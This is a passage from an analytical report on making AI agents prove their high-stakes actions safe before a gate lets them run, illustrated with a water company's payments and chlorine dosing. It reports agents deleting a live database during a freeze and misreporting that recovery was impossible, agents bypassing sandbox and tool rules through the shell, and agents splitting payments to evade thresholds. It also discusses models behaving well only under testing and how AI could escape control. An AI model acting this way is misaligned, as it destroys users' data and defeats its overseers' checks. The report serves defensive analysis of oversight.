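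Cryptography has produced a more serious public dispute. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) describes 13 flaws in two libraries that their maker, Cryspen, promoted as formally verified. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the Signal messaging app. Kobeissi places the other four in the verified specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* argues that over a decade bugs had repeatedly appeared in wrappers and interface code, while large verified components had stayed free of them. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, reports in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) that Cryspen also said in February that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. The two sides partly disagree about what counts as such a bug, because a proof checker will accept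 a correct proof of a wrong specification even though the resulting code fails the user.

The proof checker can be wrong too. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, reports that in July Lean's checker and an independently written one both accepted a proof of a false statement, so requiring the two to agree would not have caught the error. Lean's developers had a fix available within a day of the cause being identified. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a smaller problem, also now fixed, in which Lean's definition of a text operation and the compiled code for it gave different answers. The core checker was sound, but a proof that trusted the compiled code could "prove" anything. The company's gate should therefore reject proofs that depend on extra assumptions, such as trust in compiled code, and stop accepting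 proofs altogether while its checker has a known flaw.

Most of the water company's risk is probably in the code between the gate and the bank. If that code sends amounts in cents and the bank expects euros, the agent can prove that a payment of 4,800 euros is safe while the bank receives an order for 480,000 euros. One test payment would reveal this error, which no proof about the ledger would catch. The company should send test payments through every tool, compare what the bank received with what the proof covered, and repeat the tests whenever the bank changes its interface.

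### Whether the goods are acceptable

Some of what the company wants can't be written as a formula. For example, it may want to pay for a chlorine sensor only after receiving an acceptable one. The company could leave that judgement to an agreed expert procedure, as the travel contract does for hotels. The expert could also be a vision model or a human reviewer, and a pending verdict wouldn't release the payment.

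An expert's judgment of whether an accepted sensor is adequate depends heavily on the evidence the expert sees. If the supplier provides the photographs and calibration certificate, it can choose or forge them to win approval. A measurement by the company's own technician is better evidence because she gains nothing from a favourable verdict.

Repeated attempts are another weakness. A recorded verdict applies only to the evidence it was based on, so a supplier can get a new verdict by submitting new photographs. Suppose the expert wrongly accepts a bad sensor one time in twenty, independently each time. A supplier that may submit ten sets of photographs then has about a 40% chance of getting a bad sensor accepted. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore advise the parties to limit repeated attempts, specify when new evidence justifies another review, and test the expert beforehand on borderline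 and deliberately misleading cases. They acknowledge that these measures need their own evaluation, which checking the proofs can't provide.

### Who answers for each assumption

These assumptions are easy to lose track of, especially when different people are responsible for them. Safety engineers keep track of them with an assurance case, a structured argument that a system has some property, with evidence for each condition it relies on. Ciliberto and colleagues draw theirs as a tree, with the claim that the payments are safe at the top. The branches break that claim into more specific conditions until each has been handled in at least one of four ways: somebody has proved it, a named party has taken responsibility for it, the parties have reduced the risk that it fails, or they have accepted that risk.

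For the invoice, part of the assurance case might look like this:

| Condition | Link | Treatment | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts only true statements | The proof itself | Reduced risk: several checkers, prompt updates | The gate's supplier |
| The gate reserves money before it sends a payment | Fidelity | Proof about the gate's code | The gate's engineers |
| Only the gate holds the bank credentials | Coverage and fidelity | Responsibility, with regular audits | The IT department |
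| No payment costs more than its limit | Coverage and fidelity | Responsibility, under the bank's terms | The bank |
| The register has the right account | Fidelity | Reduced risk: a phone call before any change | The finance department |
| The rules cover everything the company cares about | Adequacy | Accepted risk | The finance manager |

The table shows where the company relies on somebody's word. A party's taking responsibility for a condition isn't evidence that the condition holds. The bank's promise to refund an overcharge helps the company after a failure, but only the bank's records and the company's tests can show whether the bank respects its limits. Some remedies could run automatically. For instance, the gate could compare its instructions with the bank's statement every evening and claim a refund from a deposit if they differ. That remedy would need its own model and conditions.

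If the bank revises its fees, the company can also use the tree to find every proof that relies on them. Without the tree, it would have to review every proof, and would probably review none. But the tree contains only the assumptions that somebody thought of, so engineers should add to it whenever an incident reveals another.

The last row would have to be different for the chlorine dose. Although the finance manager can accept a risk to the company's own money, she can't reasonably accept one on behalf of everyone who drinks the water. Somebody outside the company, such as the drinking-water regulator, should therefore review the limits in the specification and the model of the pipes before the assistant is allowed to change the dose.

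## Delay, cost and the pressure to skip the proof

A regulator's review of the pipe model would take an engineer weeks, and someone would have to repeat it whenever the network changed. A proof requirement has four drawbacks. People have to write, review and update the specification and models, the agent has to find proofs, the gate has to check them, and the gate will block some valid actions.

In the invoice example, the proof requirement cost 6.90 euros per payment, and 6 euros of that was for the payment model. If finding and checking proofs became free, the smallest payment worth a proof would fall only from 1,150 euros to about 1,130. If the model cost half as much, the minimum would fall to 650 euros.

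### Delay at the gate and delay after a change

The measured delay at the gate is tiny. LeanGuard found and checked its repairs in milliseconds. Ciliberto and colleagues estimate that the Airlock needs microseconds between operations, while an agent takes seconds to prepare a request. The checker also runs alongside the control step without pausing it. But it is still unknown how long agents need to find the Airlock's proofs. Rashie argues that Lean removes formal verification as a bottleneck in trading, but his design does the slow work before trading starts, which shortens the wait without reducing the amount of work.

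Refusals can cost far more than computing, as the ordinary tasks that agents lost under LeanGuard's read-only setup showed.

The longest delays come when something changes. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. Adding one feature took about a person-year of re-verification. Engineers at Amazon's cloud business had a related problem with a verified program for access decisions. Small, seemingly unrelated edits made old proofs fail, and as the code grew, this began to delay releases. At the water company, if the bank changed its interface and the proofs failed while forty suppliers were waiting for their money, somebody would ask for an exception to the proof requirement.

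### Proofs have become much cheaper than statements

Donaldson, who spent years on formal methods before moving to software testing, thinks the best models of late 2025 were suddenly much better at writing formal proofs. Later results support him. Fifteen people took six years to put the proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification of finite simple groups, into a form that a computer could check. According to 韩's *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (2026), a Chinese team's AI system exceeded that amount of work in seven months of 2026. In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a formalization of the whole classification. Dozens of agents working under the company's staff had finished it in 24 days, and it runs to 43.1 million lines of Lean.

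The statement about the invoice is trivial to prove compared with theorems that AI agents have already proved formally. Agents took 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard held a five-year grant for the same job. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* says the agents wrote about six billion output tokens (the units of text that a model writes) for a proof with 29,500 intermediate theorems. At a made-up price of 20 euros per million tokens, the output would cost 120,000 euros, or about 4 euros per theorem, not counting what the agents read. Agents on three personal subscriptions also proved a smaller but still serious result, Vinogradov's theorem on sums of three primes, in three days.

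But the agents didn't have to write the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. A program confirmed that their finished proof matched it. They did have to define many concepts along the way, but a wrong definition could only have made the proof fail, because the final statement didn't depend on it. In a payment model, a definition such as what counts as a fee is part of the statement. If it is wrong, the proof still succeeds and the company gets a guarantee about the wrong thing.

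*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write specifications. Experts wrote specifications for 164 short programming exercises, which took several person-weeks, and models then did the same exercises. To pass, a model's specification had to accept example pairs of correct input and output and reject pairs from deliberately broken programs. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview from late 2025, passed on 28% of the exercises.

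That score understates the model's ability, because a specification counted as accepting an example only if a model could prove that the example met it. Gemini managed to prove that the correct examples met the experts' specifications for only 50 of the 164, not far above the 46 that passed with the specifications it wrote itself. The test therefore measured skill at proving at least as much as skill at writing specifications, and models have since become much better at proving.

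I think rules have become easy to draft but not to review. The water company could let a model draft its rules and have people correct them, as in LeanGuard, where the corrections came to fewer than 14 lines per tool. But Donaldson stresses that reviewing specifications matters more when machines write the proofs. He also expects AI assistance to leave fewer people with deep expertise in formal methods and many more who know just enough, which could make good reviewers scarce.

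Formalising a text can expose problems in it. Axiom's agents found 34 noteworthy places where the published proofs needed a correction or a different argument, although specialists had studied the work for decades. Far fewer people have read a company's payment policy carefully, so a model that translates it into Lean will probably find gaps. The finance manager will still have to spend time deciding how to fill them.

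### How people treat repeated checks

A proof requirement mostly interrupts the agent, which doesn't tire of repeated checks. But when the gate blocks an action, the request often goes to a person. Coding agents have been asking for permission for years, so there is good evidence about how people respond to repeated requests.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. The high rate is partly justified because most prompts concern harmless commands, but the paid testers also approved most of the dangerous ones.

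Many users have turned off the prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 5% of active command-line users had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% let a programming language such as Python run freely, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with handwritten shell rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

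Users also give agents more freedom as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 study, new users let Claude Code approve everything in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. So they have partly moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That is reasonable for code that can be restored, but a bad habit for payments.

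For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to flatter themselves in such surveys, so the real figures are probably worse. One interviewee said the agent no longer saved time because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

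Having users write the rules beforehand may not help. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The rules people wrote blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving approval to an automated reviewer. They set most of their rules to "ask me", and when the agent asked, they usually approved the overreach.

Whether the hybrid works therefore depends mainly on how often the gate wrongly refuses an action. If it wrongly blocks 2% of 1,000 payments a year, the finance manager sees 20 requests a year and can ring the supplier about each one. Waghmare and Sufi's gate would have stopped each ordinary run about 1.6 times on average. An assistant with a hundred tasks a day would then send her 160 requests a day, and she would soon approve them without checking.

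### Four ways around the requirement

Suppose the water company starts requiring a proof for every payment above 1,150 euros, the break-even point. Even if nobody there wants to abolish the requirement, it can gradually weaken within a year.

**Exceptions become routine.** After the bank changes its fees, urgent transfers fail the proof until an engineer updates the model, so the finance manager gets a button that lets urgent payments skip it. Soon a tenth of payments go through this route. The company can lose more than a tenth of its protection, because people who forge invoices often claim that the payment is urgent. If half of the harmful payments take the urgent route, the requirement stops 30% of all harmful payments instead of 60%, and its benefit falls from 28.80 euros per payment to 14.40.

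**Actions move to a lower tier.** After six months without a fraud, someone may propose treating payments to known suppliers as routine. The clean record can't show what would happen without the gate, because the gate was stopping the bad payments. Under *Progent*'s rule, any widening of an agent's rights needs approval, so a person has to review the proposal, and she will need the gate's list of refused payments to judge it. Coding agents make it even easier to lower an action's tier, with an "always allow" button. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of such products, warns that these choices silently widen what the system trusts.

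An agent can avoid the proof requirement by splitting an action into smaller ones that fall below the threshold. A 4,800-euro invoice, for example, becomes five payments of 960 euros. American banks must report cash transactions above 10,000 dollars, and so many people split their deposits to avoid the reports that Congress made the splitting a crime in 1986. An agent may split a payment without meaning any harm, because it has learned the limit from the refusal and still has a bill to pay. Applying the threshold to a running total for each payee prevents this.

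Suppose a tax payment is due at midnight and the proof checker is down, so an administrator sets the gate to record calls without blocking them. The payment goes out, but on Monday nobody remembers to turn blocking back on. Overrides should therefore expire automatically, as good emergency access does.

Parts of this have already happened to coding agents. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them. In 77 of the reports, a rule covered the agent's built-in file tools but left the same operation available through the shell. An agent that couldn't delete a file with the tool used the shell's delete command. Several products also offered to rerun commands outside the sandbox when they failed inside it, and after enough of these offers users turned the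 sandbox off.

### Deleted databases and broken services

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software founders' community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones.

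Any sensible classification would have required a proof here. The rule "no call may change the live tables during a freeze" is easy to write, and a command that deletes the tables breaks it in every modelled outcome, so no proof of compliance exists. The requirement would have prevented the deletion only if the agent had no other way to reach the database.

In the same month, Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, destroyed a user's files in a case where a proof requirement probably wouldn't have applied. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, had asked it to move the contents of a folder into a new one. By his account, the command to create the new folder failed and the agent didn't notice. Each move then renamed a file to the same name, overwriting the previous file. Most schemes would put moving a user's own files in a low tier, because moving them back is easy. A simple check that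 the destination existed would have prevented the loss.

In the third case, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had chosen to delete and recreate an environment in December 2025, which interrupted an AWS service for 13 hours. Amazon disputed this account and blamed an employee's overly broad access rights. Deleting a live environment belongs in the top tier, and a check of the planned changes would have caught it. But if Amazon is right about the cause, the agent could act with an engineer's full rights, and, as in the PocketOS case, a gate helps only if it holds the credentials rather than the agent.

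Zhong and colleagues' collection shows how typical these cases are of reported failures, but not how often failures happen, since people rarely post about uneventful sessions. Among the 207 reports with actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 39% involved deletion and 44% involved writing, such as replacing a source file with a stub. Requiring proof only for deletions would have missed the larger group. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project folder. A proof that every change stays inside the folder would suit those cases, provided the model of the shell was accurate. One agent meant to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder, because the shell treats that character as shorthand for the home folder. To prevent harm inside the project, the gate's rules would have to specify which files matter.

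Where the report made clear whether the owner could recover, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. For files, a good way to undo changes is probably a better remedy than a proof. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject it in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions. The company can't hold back a bank transfer or a chlorine dose this way, so it should require proofs for those actions first.

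### Why a seller would rather not ask

Sellers know that products that interrupt less win customers. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes colleagues who hated approving prompts but whose company's lawyers and security staff wouldn't let them skip the checks. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and began making it the default for new sessions on its main paid plans in August. It also stopped charging those customers for the computing used by auto mode's classifier. Business customers who adopted auto mode proposed about 25% more code changes, though the keenest users may have adopted it first.

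Sandbox settings show the same pressure. Of the six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared, three left the sandbox off unless the user turned it on, two offered to run failed commands outside it, and one had none. A seller that required a formal model for each tool would add weeks of work before the customer could connect anything, while a rival could offer the same agent the same day without that requirement.

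Part of the harm also falls on people who had no say. Suppose the water company bears only a fifth of the loss when it pays a forged invoice, because the bank or the real supplier absorbs the rest. Its benefit from the proof then falls from 28.80 euros per payment to 5.76, which is less than the 6.90 the proof costs it. The company would drop the requirement for these payments, even though keeping it would leave everyone, taken together, better off.

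### When a guarantee lets customers delegate more

The opposite argument is that a guarantee is worth paying for because it lets a company delegate work it would otherwise keep. Salerno and colleagues' survey gives this some support, since about 82% of respondents were more willing to grant a request in an isolated environment, and 81% were more willing when the agent's access had clear bounds. The American banks and brokers that currently shut out customers' agents might let some in if the agents' orders came with proofs about amounts and payees.

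A rough calculation shows when proof is also cheaper than human approval. If the finance manager takes five minutes to approve a payment and her time costs 40 euros an hour, each approval costs 3.33 euros. The proof requirement costs 6,000 euros a year for the model plus 90 cents per payment. Her approval is therefore cheaper below about 2,500 payments a year. At 10,000 payments, approvals would cost about 33,000 euros and proofs 15,000, and the quality of her reviews would be much worse by the end of the year.

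Large firms have reason to want proofs, but they can also accept weaker assurance. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because tired engineers were about to bypass the checks entirely. It let them delegate more, even though its classifier misses some overreach. Customers seem to buy enough reassurance to satisfy their security department, and so far that hasn't required formal proof. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which are roughly the actions for which the hybrid would require proof.

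### Proofs that many companies can share

The best way to reduce the cost of a payment model is to write it once and share it. Ciliberto and colleagues propose capability modules, which bundle a tool's software with its formal model and with proofs that hold under stated conditions. One company could use a payment module with a monthly cap and another with a list of payees, without proving again that the module records each instruction before sending it. If a hundred companies the size of the water company shared the 6,000 euros, the cost per payment would fall from 6.90 euros to 96 cents and the break-even payment from 1,150 euros to 160, which would remove much of the temptation to make exceptions.

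Each company that uses a shared module still has to meet the proof's conditions itself. It has to make sure that only the gate holds its bank credentials, and check that its modules don't interfere with one another. For example, a supplier may charge an earlier payment while the agent is placing a new order, so the payment module has to allow for charges that arrive when it is idle. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that if modules pass this check, their separate guarantees carry over to the combined system. A mistake in a shared model would affect every company using it at once, but many more people would be looking for it, and on balance I think sharing is worth the risk.

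### Liability and insurance

Liability law can make whoever chose to skip the proof pay for the loss. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a person injured by a faulty agent can claim against its maker without proving negligence. But the directive covers lost data only if the owner didn't use it for work, so Lemkin could not have claimed for his database. Business customers depend on their contracts, which usually cap what the software seller will pay.

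Insurance could put a price on the risks that liability leaves open. An insurer could refuse to cover any top-tier payment for which the gate has no record of an accepted proof, checking the log after a loss. Each exception would then leave the company uninsured for that payment from the day somebody granted it. Without such a condition, insurance makes the problem worse, because the company has less reason to prevent losses that the insurer covers. However, the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims.

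Neither liability nor insurance works for the chlorine dose. A company with assets of 5 million euros can't pay damages of 20 million, so the threat of being sued for the other 15 million doesn't deter it. An insurer has no record of past disasters to base a premium on. A regulator therefore has to require the proof.

### Auditing the exceptions

An auditor who samples the gate's log can easily miss payments that skipped the proof. If 20 of the year's 1,000 payments skipped it and the auditor checks 50 at random, there is a 36% chance of seeing none of them. The log may also leave out payments that went around the gate. A better check starts from the bank statement and uses a program to match every payment to an accepted proof, which takes seconds and covers all 1,000. Any payment without a match is an exception, even if nobody labeled it as one.

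Counting exceptions isn't enough, as the urgent button showed. The auditor should compare the money lost through exceptions with the money lost elsewhere, as European payment providers already must, and add up payments by payee to find split invoices. The auditor should also list separately each action that the company moved to a lower tier during the year, since a company could otherwise cut its exception rate to zero by reclassifying everything.

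Reuters reported on 3 December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the agent developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, under an accord they signed with the White House in September. The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start before anyone has decided what they should measure. They could usefully ask how many of the companies' own agents run with their checks switched off, and who allowed it. They won't visit the water company, so it will have to count its own exceptions or wait for its insurer to ask about them.

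## How much catastrophic risk a partial requirement removes

The disasters that a proof requirement prevented can only be estimated, unlike the payments that skipped the proof, which the water company can count. Anyone estimating the requirement's effect on catastrophic risk must first decide what counts as a catastrophe.

California's 2025 law on large AI developers, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Only certain conduct by the model counts, such as an autonomous cyberattack or expert-level help in making a biological weapon, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. A bad chlorine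 dose could injure more than 50 people, but a thief who emptied the water company's bank account would do far less than a billion dollars of damage.

The Californian test requires a "single incident", so it excludes harm that builds up over years, such as people gradually losing control of institutions they depend on. An estimate of catastrophic risk should therefore be the yearly chance of either a qualifying incident or a gradual loss of control.

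### An estimate with four factors

Suppose that the hybrid became a general rule for AI agents. The share of catastrophic risk that it removes is roughly

g × r × e × (1 − d).

- g is the share of the risk that passes through the kinds of action that require a proof.
- r is the share of those actions that the classification authority correctly puts in the proof tier.
- e is the gate's effectiveness, the share of harmful actions in that tier that it stops.
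- d is displacement, the share of the stopped harm that happens anyway by a route that the gate doesn't check.

In the cost rule for payments, r meant something closer to what e means here. With invented values of 0.6 for g, 0.95 for r, 0.99 for e and 0.3 for d, the requirement removes about 40% of the risk. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

| Change | Share of risk removed |
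|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Perfect gate (e = 1) | 39.9% |
| Perfect classification (r = 1) | 41.6% |
| More risk passes through gated actions (g = 0.8) | 52.7% |
| Less risk passes through gated actions (g = 0.3) | 19.8% |
| Less displacement (d = 0.1) | 50.8% |
| More displacement (d = 0.6) | 22.6% |

Making the gate perfect would remove less than half a percentage point more of the risk, because the gate already stops nearly every harmful action that reaches it. With perfect classification as well, the hybrid could remove at most g × (1 − d), or 42%, of the risk. Under these assumptions, extending the requirement to another dangerous kind of action would improve safety much more than a better proof checker would.

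Setting e to 0.99 assumes good specifications, though. In the invoice example, the requirement stopped only 60% of harmful payments, because the others met every condition. If gates did no better against catastrophic actions, the hybrid would remove about 24% of the risk, and improving the specifications would matter a great deal.

Because r is an average, it describes accidents better than attacks. If 5% of dangerous actions are in a tier that is too low, about 5% of accidents will involve one of them, but an attacker will look for those actions.

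### Which routes to catastrophe need a gated action

The size of g depends on whether each route to catastrophe requires a gated action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, is the best survey of those routes. It covers evidence published before December 2025, so it understates what agents can do now.

The location of the gate matters as much as the route. A gate on the water company's assistant checks only that assistant, whereas a gate on the dosing pump checks every command the pump receives. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers can download capable open-weight models and run them on their own computers without oversight. Attackers won't put a gate on their own agents, so only a gate at the target can stop those agents.

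An attack on a water works or a power grid usually ends with a command to a machine, and a gate on the machine can block that command. The earlier stages, in which attackers choose a target, find a weakness in its software and break in, are ordinary computing. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that attackers had used its models for 80–90% of the work in one intrusion, and in 2026 agents broke into real systems during security tests. A gate at the pump would still block a dangerous dose ordered by such an intruder, unless the intruder also controlled the gate or reached the pump by another link. But some attacks on infrastructure never touch a machine's controls. Locking a hospital out of its records, for example, takes only the ability to overwrite files, which Hsu and colleagues classify as reversible.

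The gate works best against theft of funds, because stolen money has to leave an account. The Bangladesh Bank thieves tried to take almost a billion dollars, so a theft on the scale of California's threshold is possible. A gate that holds the only bank credentials covers these transfers unless a convincing email persuades a clerk to send the money herself. Cryptocurrency is harder to protect, because anyone with a copy of the secret key can move it.

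For engineered pathogens, AI systems mostly contribute advice, which a gate on an agent's actions doesn't check. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3, now an old model, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. A gate could check one step, the order for synthetic DNA. A supplier could require a proof that no ordered sequence matches a list of dangerous ones, whoever placed the order.

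Such a proof would be narrow. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects to a stronger proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, that synthesis machines should prove their DNA safe for humans, saying it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Checking a sequence against a list is far easier, but a newly designed sequence may match nothing on it. Researchers have already used an AI model to generate a significantly modified virus, although it infects only bacteria. A supplier without a gate could also fill an order that another had refused, so this route often includes a gated action but does not require one.

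Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. According to Bengio and colleagues, it requires a system that has the necessary abilities, tends to use them against people's wishes, and is deployed where it has the opportunity. Proof requirements affect only the opportunity, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. A system trying to escape control would probably need computers, accounts and money, so requiring proofs for renting machines, copying models and granting credentials would block some of its options. It might still persuade an employee to help, or exploit a software flaw that nobody had noticed.

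An agent could have written the flawed software. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, tracked public servers that offer tools to agents and found signs of AI assistance in 62% of those created in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. If a misaligned agent writes the payment tool, the tool's formal model may leave out something the tool can do.

When AI gains influence slowly, there is no decisive step for a gate to check. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer control the outcome. At the water company, the assistant might draft the tariffs, choose the contractors and plan the repairs to everyone's satisfaction, and each action could meet its specification. After five years, perhaps nobody there could run the works without it. There is some early evidence that skills fade in this way. In one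 clinical study, doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how these judgements could produce a value for g. The last two columns give the share of each risk that passes through a gated action, first if gates protect the targets and then if willing companies gate only their own agents.

| Route | Share of all catastrophic risk | Gates at the targets | Gates on willing companies' agents |
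|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on infrastructure | 30% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Theft of funds | 10% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Engineered pathogens | 25% | 0.6 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 25% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Slow accumulation of influence | 10% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| g | | 0.60 | 0.20 |

With a g of 0.20 and the other values unchanged, the hybrid removes only 13% of the risk. The true figure would probably be lower, because displacement is easier when most agents have no gate. The result also depends on how a person divides the risk among the routes. Attributing 70% of it to loss of control, and scaling the other routes down in proportion, gives a g of 0.48 even with gates at the targets.

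### Harm from many minor actions

Actions below a threshold can still cause harm. If the water company exempts payments of up to 100 euros, a hijacked assistant can move 9,000 euros without any proof by making a hundred payments of 90 euros. A rule on running totals stops this within one account.

A limit on each company's total payments fails when the payments are spread across many companies. A hundred agents at a hundred companies can each send 90 euros without any company exceeding its limit. A payment network could add up the payments by recipient, but this wouldn't help if the money went to many recipients.

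Stealing a billion euros in payments of 90 euros would take about 11 million payments, far too many for one company's assistant. A fault in a model that millions of agents share could be more serious. Stein warns that an alignment failure in a widely used model reaches every agent built on it, and that financial agents withdrawing money at the same time could start a bank run. Every withdrawal would be genuine, with a valid proof that the customer has enough money, but together they would deplete the bank's reserves, which the customers' specifications don't cover. Stein adds that such harms are still mostly theoretical.

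Small chances of a leak add up, as small payments do. Suppose that the company must not reveal a client's name to a contractor, and that each of 20 emails has a 3% chance of doing so. Each email would be allowed under a 5% limit, but the chance that at least one reveals the name is 46% if the chances are independent, and up to 60% if they aren't. The cumulative bound in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* would catch this without assuming independence, because it covers the worst case.

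*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, identifies a similar problem in whole tasks. In a study based on τ-Bench, stopping most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead agents to complete tasks safely, and results on two other benchmarks show the same pattern. Run-time monitoring is the most mature approach in the survey, but it guarantees safety only for one or a few steps.

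The Airlock avoids this weakness within one contract, because its constraint covers the running total at every instant. But a hundred Airlocks can each preserve their own constraint while together breaking a limit that nobody wrote down. Enforcing such a limit requires a shared record of what all the agents have done. Competing companies may refuse to keep one, and it would be a tempting target for attackers.

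### The case for covering only the worst actions

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that securing only what people can define formally still substantially reduces the ways agents could exploit a system. It ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), engineers can try to prove that AI-written code or a containment measure meets a precise specification, but current methods can't give strong assurance about how frontier models behave. Requiring proofs for payments and pumps, but not for conversation, fits these limits.

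The worst actions also seem to be rare, since few of the calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. Engineers could therefore focus their modelling on a small part of what agents do.

Partial verification has worked on real machines. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified components withstood sustained red-team attacks on systems including a manned helicopter. The engineers had verified critical components but not every program on board. This result concerns software security, where the specification is unusually clear, so it supports gates on computers and machines more than gates on decisions about people.

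Supporters can also argue that an incomplete gate is still worth having because, when protections are combined, their chances of failure multiply. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one protection that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. The single protection leaves a 1% chance of disaster. The ten leave a chance of one in ten billion, if their failures are independent and a disaster requires all of them to fail.

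In the chlorine example, the cutoff switch reduced dangerous doses from one in ten years to one in 2,000 years. If a proof requirement also stopped 99% of the remaining dangerous doses, the rate would fall to one in 200,000 years.

### Protections that fail together

That last figure holds only if the gate and the switch fail independently. Suppose they read the same chlorine sensor, and a faulty reading causes half of the gate's misses. In those cases the switch fails too, and customers get a dangerous dose about once in 2,000 years. The shared sensor cancels nearly all of the gate's benefit. Giving the switch its own sensor would restore much of that benefit at a modest cost.

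Dung and Mai raise the same concern about AI safety research. In their example, the chance of disaster stays at 10% even with ten protections if they always fail in the same circumstances. They compared seven methods of training or designing safe AI systems against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a model pretending to share its developers' goals. The methods that are cheap and easy to adopt had almost all the same weaknesses. The comparison was theoretical, and they acknowledge that it was exploratory.

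The paper leaves out controls outside the model, such as gates, but its advice favours them. It recommends research on protections that fail for different reasons from the leading ones, even if the new protections are less reliable. A model that has learned to behave well only while people are testing it can defeat several training methods at once, but that behaviour doesn't work on a proof checker, which accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it.

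The gate loses some of this advantage if the same model acts as the company's assistant, drafts the safety specification and decides which tools belong in the top tier. A single flaw in that model could then produce a harmful request, a rule that permits it and a classification that exempts it. The proof checker would still be independent, but it checks only whether the request satisfies the rule. People or a different model should therefore review the specification and the tiers.

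### Harm that never reaches the gate

The strongest reason to expect a low g is that text and ordinary computing can do serious harm. The attacks that still succeeded against LeanGuard worked through what the agent wrote. A more worrying example comes from Anthropic, which rated groups of tool calls for risk on a scale from 1 to 10. The highest published average, 6.0, was for code that secretly stole access keys while looking like a normal feature. Anthropic thinks many of these calls came from tests. But adding a feature is an ordinary file edit, so a requirement based on irreversible actions would not check it.

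The tools people choose make the problem harder. Stein classified 177,436 public tools and estimated their use from downloads. Tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Tools for open-ended environments, such as a web browser, made up 14% of tools but 45% of downloads. Such tools mostly have no formal model, so proofs can cover only the points where an agent's actions leave an isolated environment.

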